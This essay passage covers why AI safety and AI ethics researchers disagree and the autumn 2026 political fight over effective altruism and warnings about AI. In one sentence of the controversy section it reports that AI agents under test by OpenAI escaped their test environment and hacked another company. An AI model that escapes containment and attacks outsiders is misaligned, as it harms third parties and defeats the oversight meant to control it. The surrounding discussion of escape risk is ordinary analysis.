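A shared conference also wouldn't settle how much to spend on each danger. *Views on AI aren't binary* suggests that the deepest disagreement may be over whether AI systems could escape human control. Alignment researchers generally expect this to become possible, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Two people who agreed that everyone alive has equal worth would still divide a budget differently if one put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and the other at almost nothing.

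*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some support for this. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme, into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

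That comparison is between people who fear extinction and people who don't, which isn't quite the same as the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. It also covers only the guests one programme chose. Speakers left their values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the language models had to infer them. *Views on AI aren't binary* also describes a difference in values, since alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Better forecasts would narrow the disagreement over extinction but wouldn't change this difference in values.

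### The controversy of autumn 2026

The dispute became a national political issue in September 2026. In July, OpenAI had revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Three days later, according to Singer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him.

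Trump answered that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change, and that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. On 15 September, Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that leading voices in the administration had made effective altruism a target that week. Two days later, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described effective altruists as the enemy in the government's online campaign for AI. The New York Post then ran a story linking people who wanted a slowdown, including Amodei, to effective altruism.

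Writers on the left were also attacking effective altruism, but for different reasons. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the movement's excesses are far worse than the gloom about AI that Trump complains of. The New Republic objected that effective altruists have to decide how much weight to give different people's welfare, and that this leads them to trust a chosen elite and excuse the concentration of wealth. It used the word "eugenic" for a plan to buy the Pacific island of Nauru as a bunker from which selected effective altruists could repopulate the Earth.

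The magazine attributed the plan to Sam Bankman-Fried. In the 2023 lawsuit that revealed it, FTX's new managers described a memo between his brother Gabriel and an officer of the company's foundation, which also proposed a laboratory on the island and rules for human genetic enhancement. A refuge for one's own friends is ugly favouritism, but it isn't eugenic merely because the people in it would have children. The interest in genetic enhancement does meet the broad definition of eugenics. Neither the refuge nor that interest is evidence about whether Coxon was right about AI.

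The eugenics charge also fits some of the movement's opponents. When Trump promised to appoint an official to oversee AI, he wrote that "only High I.Q. individuals need apply", according to Mother Jones. For critics who object to ranking people by IQ, this is as good an example as PELTIV.

Critics on the left and officials on the right both discredit a warning by pointing to the people who give it, but they want different things. Gebru and Bender want governments to hold AI companies to account for what they do now. The administration wants those companies to move faster, and a voter who learns only that the warnings come from a disreputable movement may well conclude that nothing needs regulating. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics now call the attack on effective altruism itself a distraction from growing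 public concern about AI.

Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, treated the merits of longtermism and the danger of AI as separate questions. Its writer called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and said it gave him pause that so many people in those circles fear AI. He added that we can't conclude from the absurdity of those ideas that "AI is fine". Another article on the site noted that the same circles are everywhere among the people building AI. If their beliefs are a reason to distrust the warnings, they are also a reason to distrust AI companies' assurances that they can build it safely.
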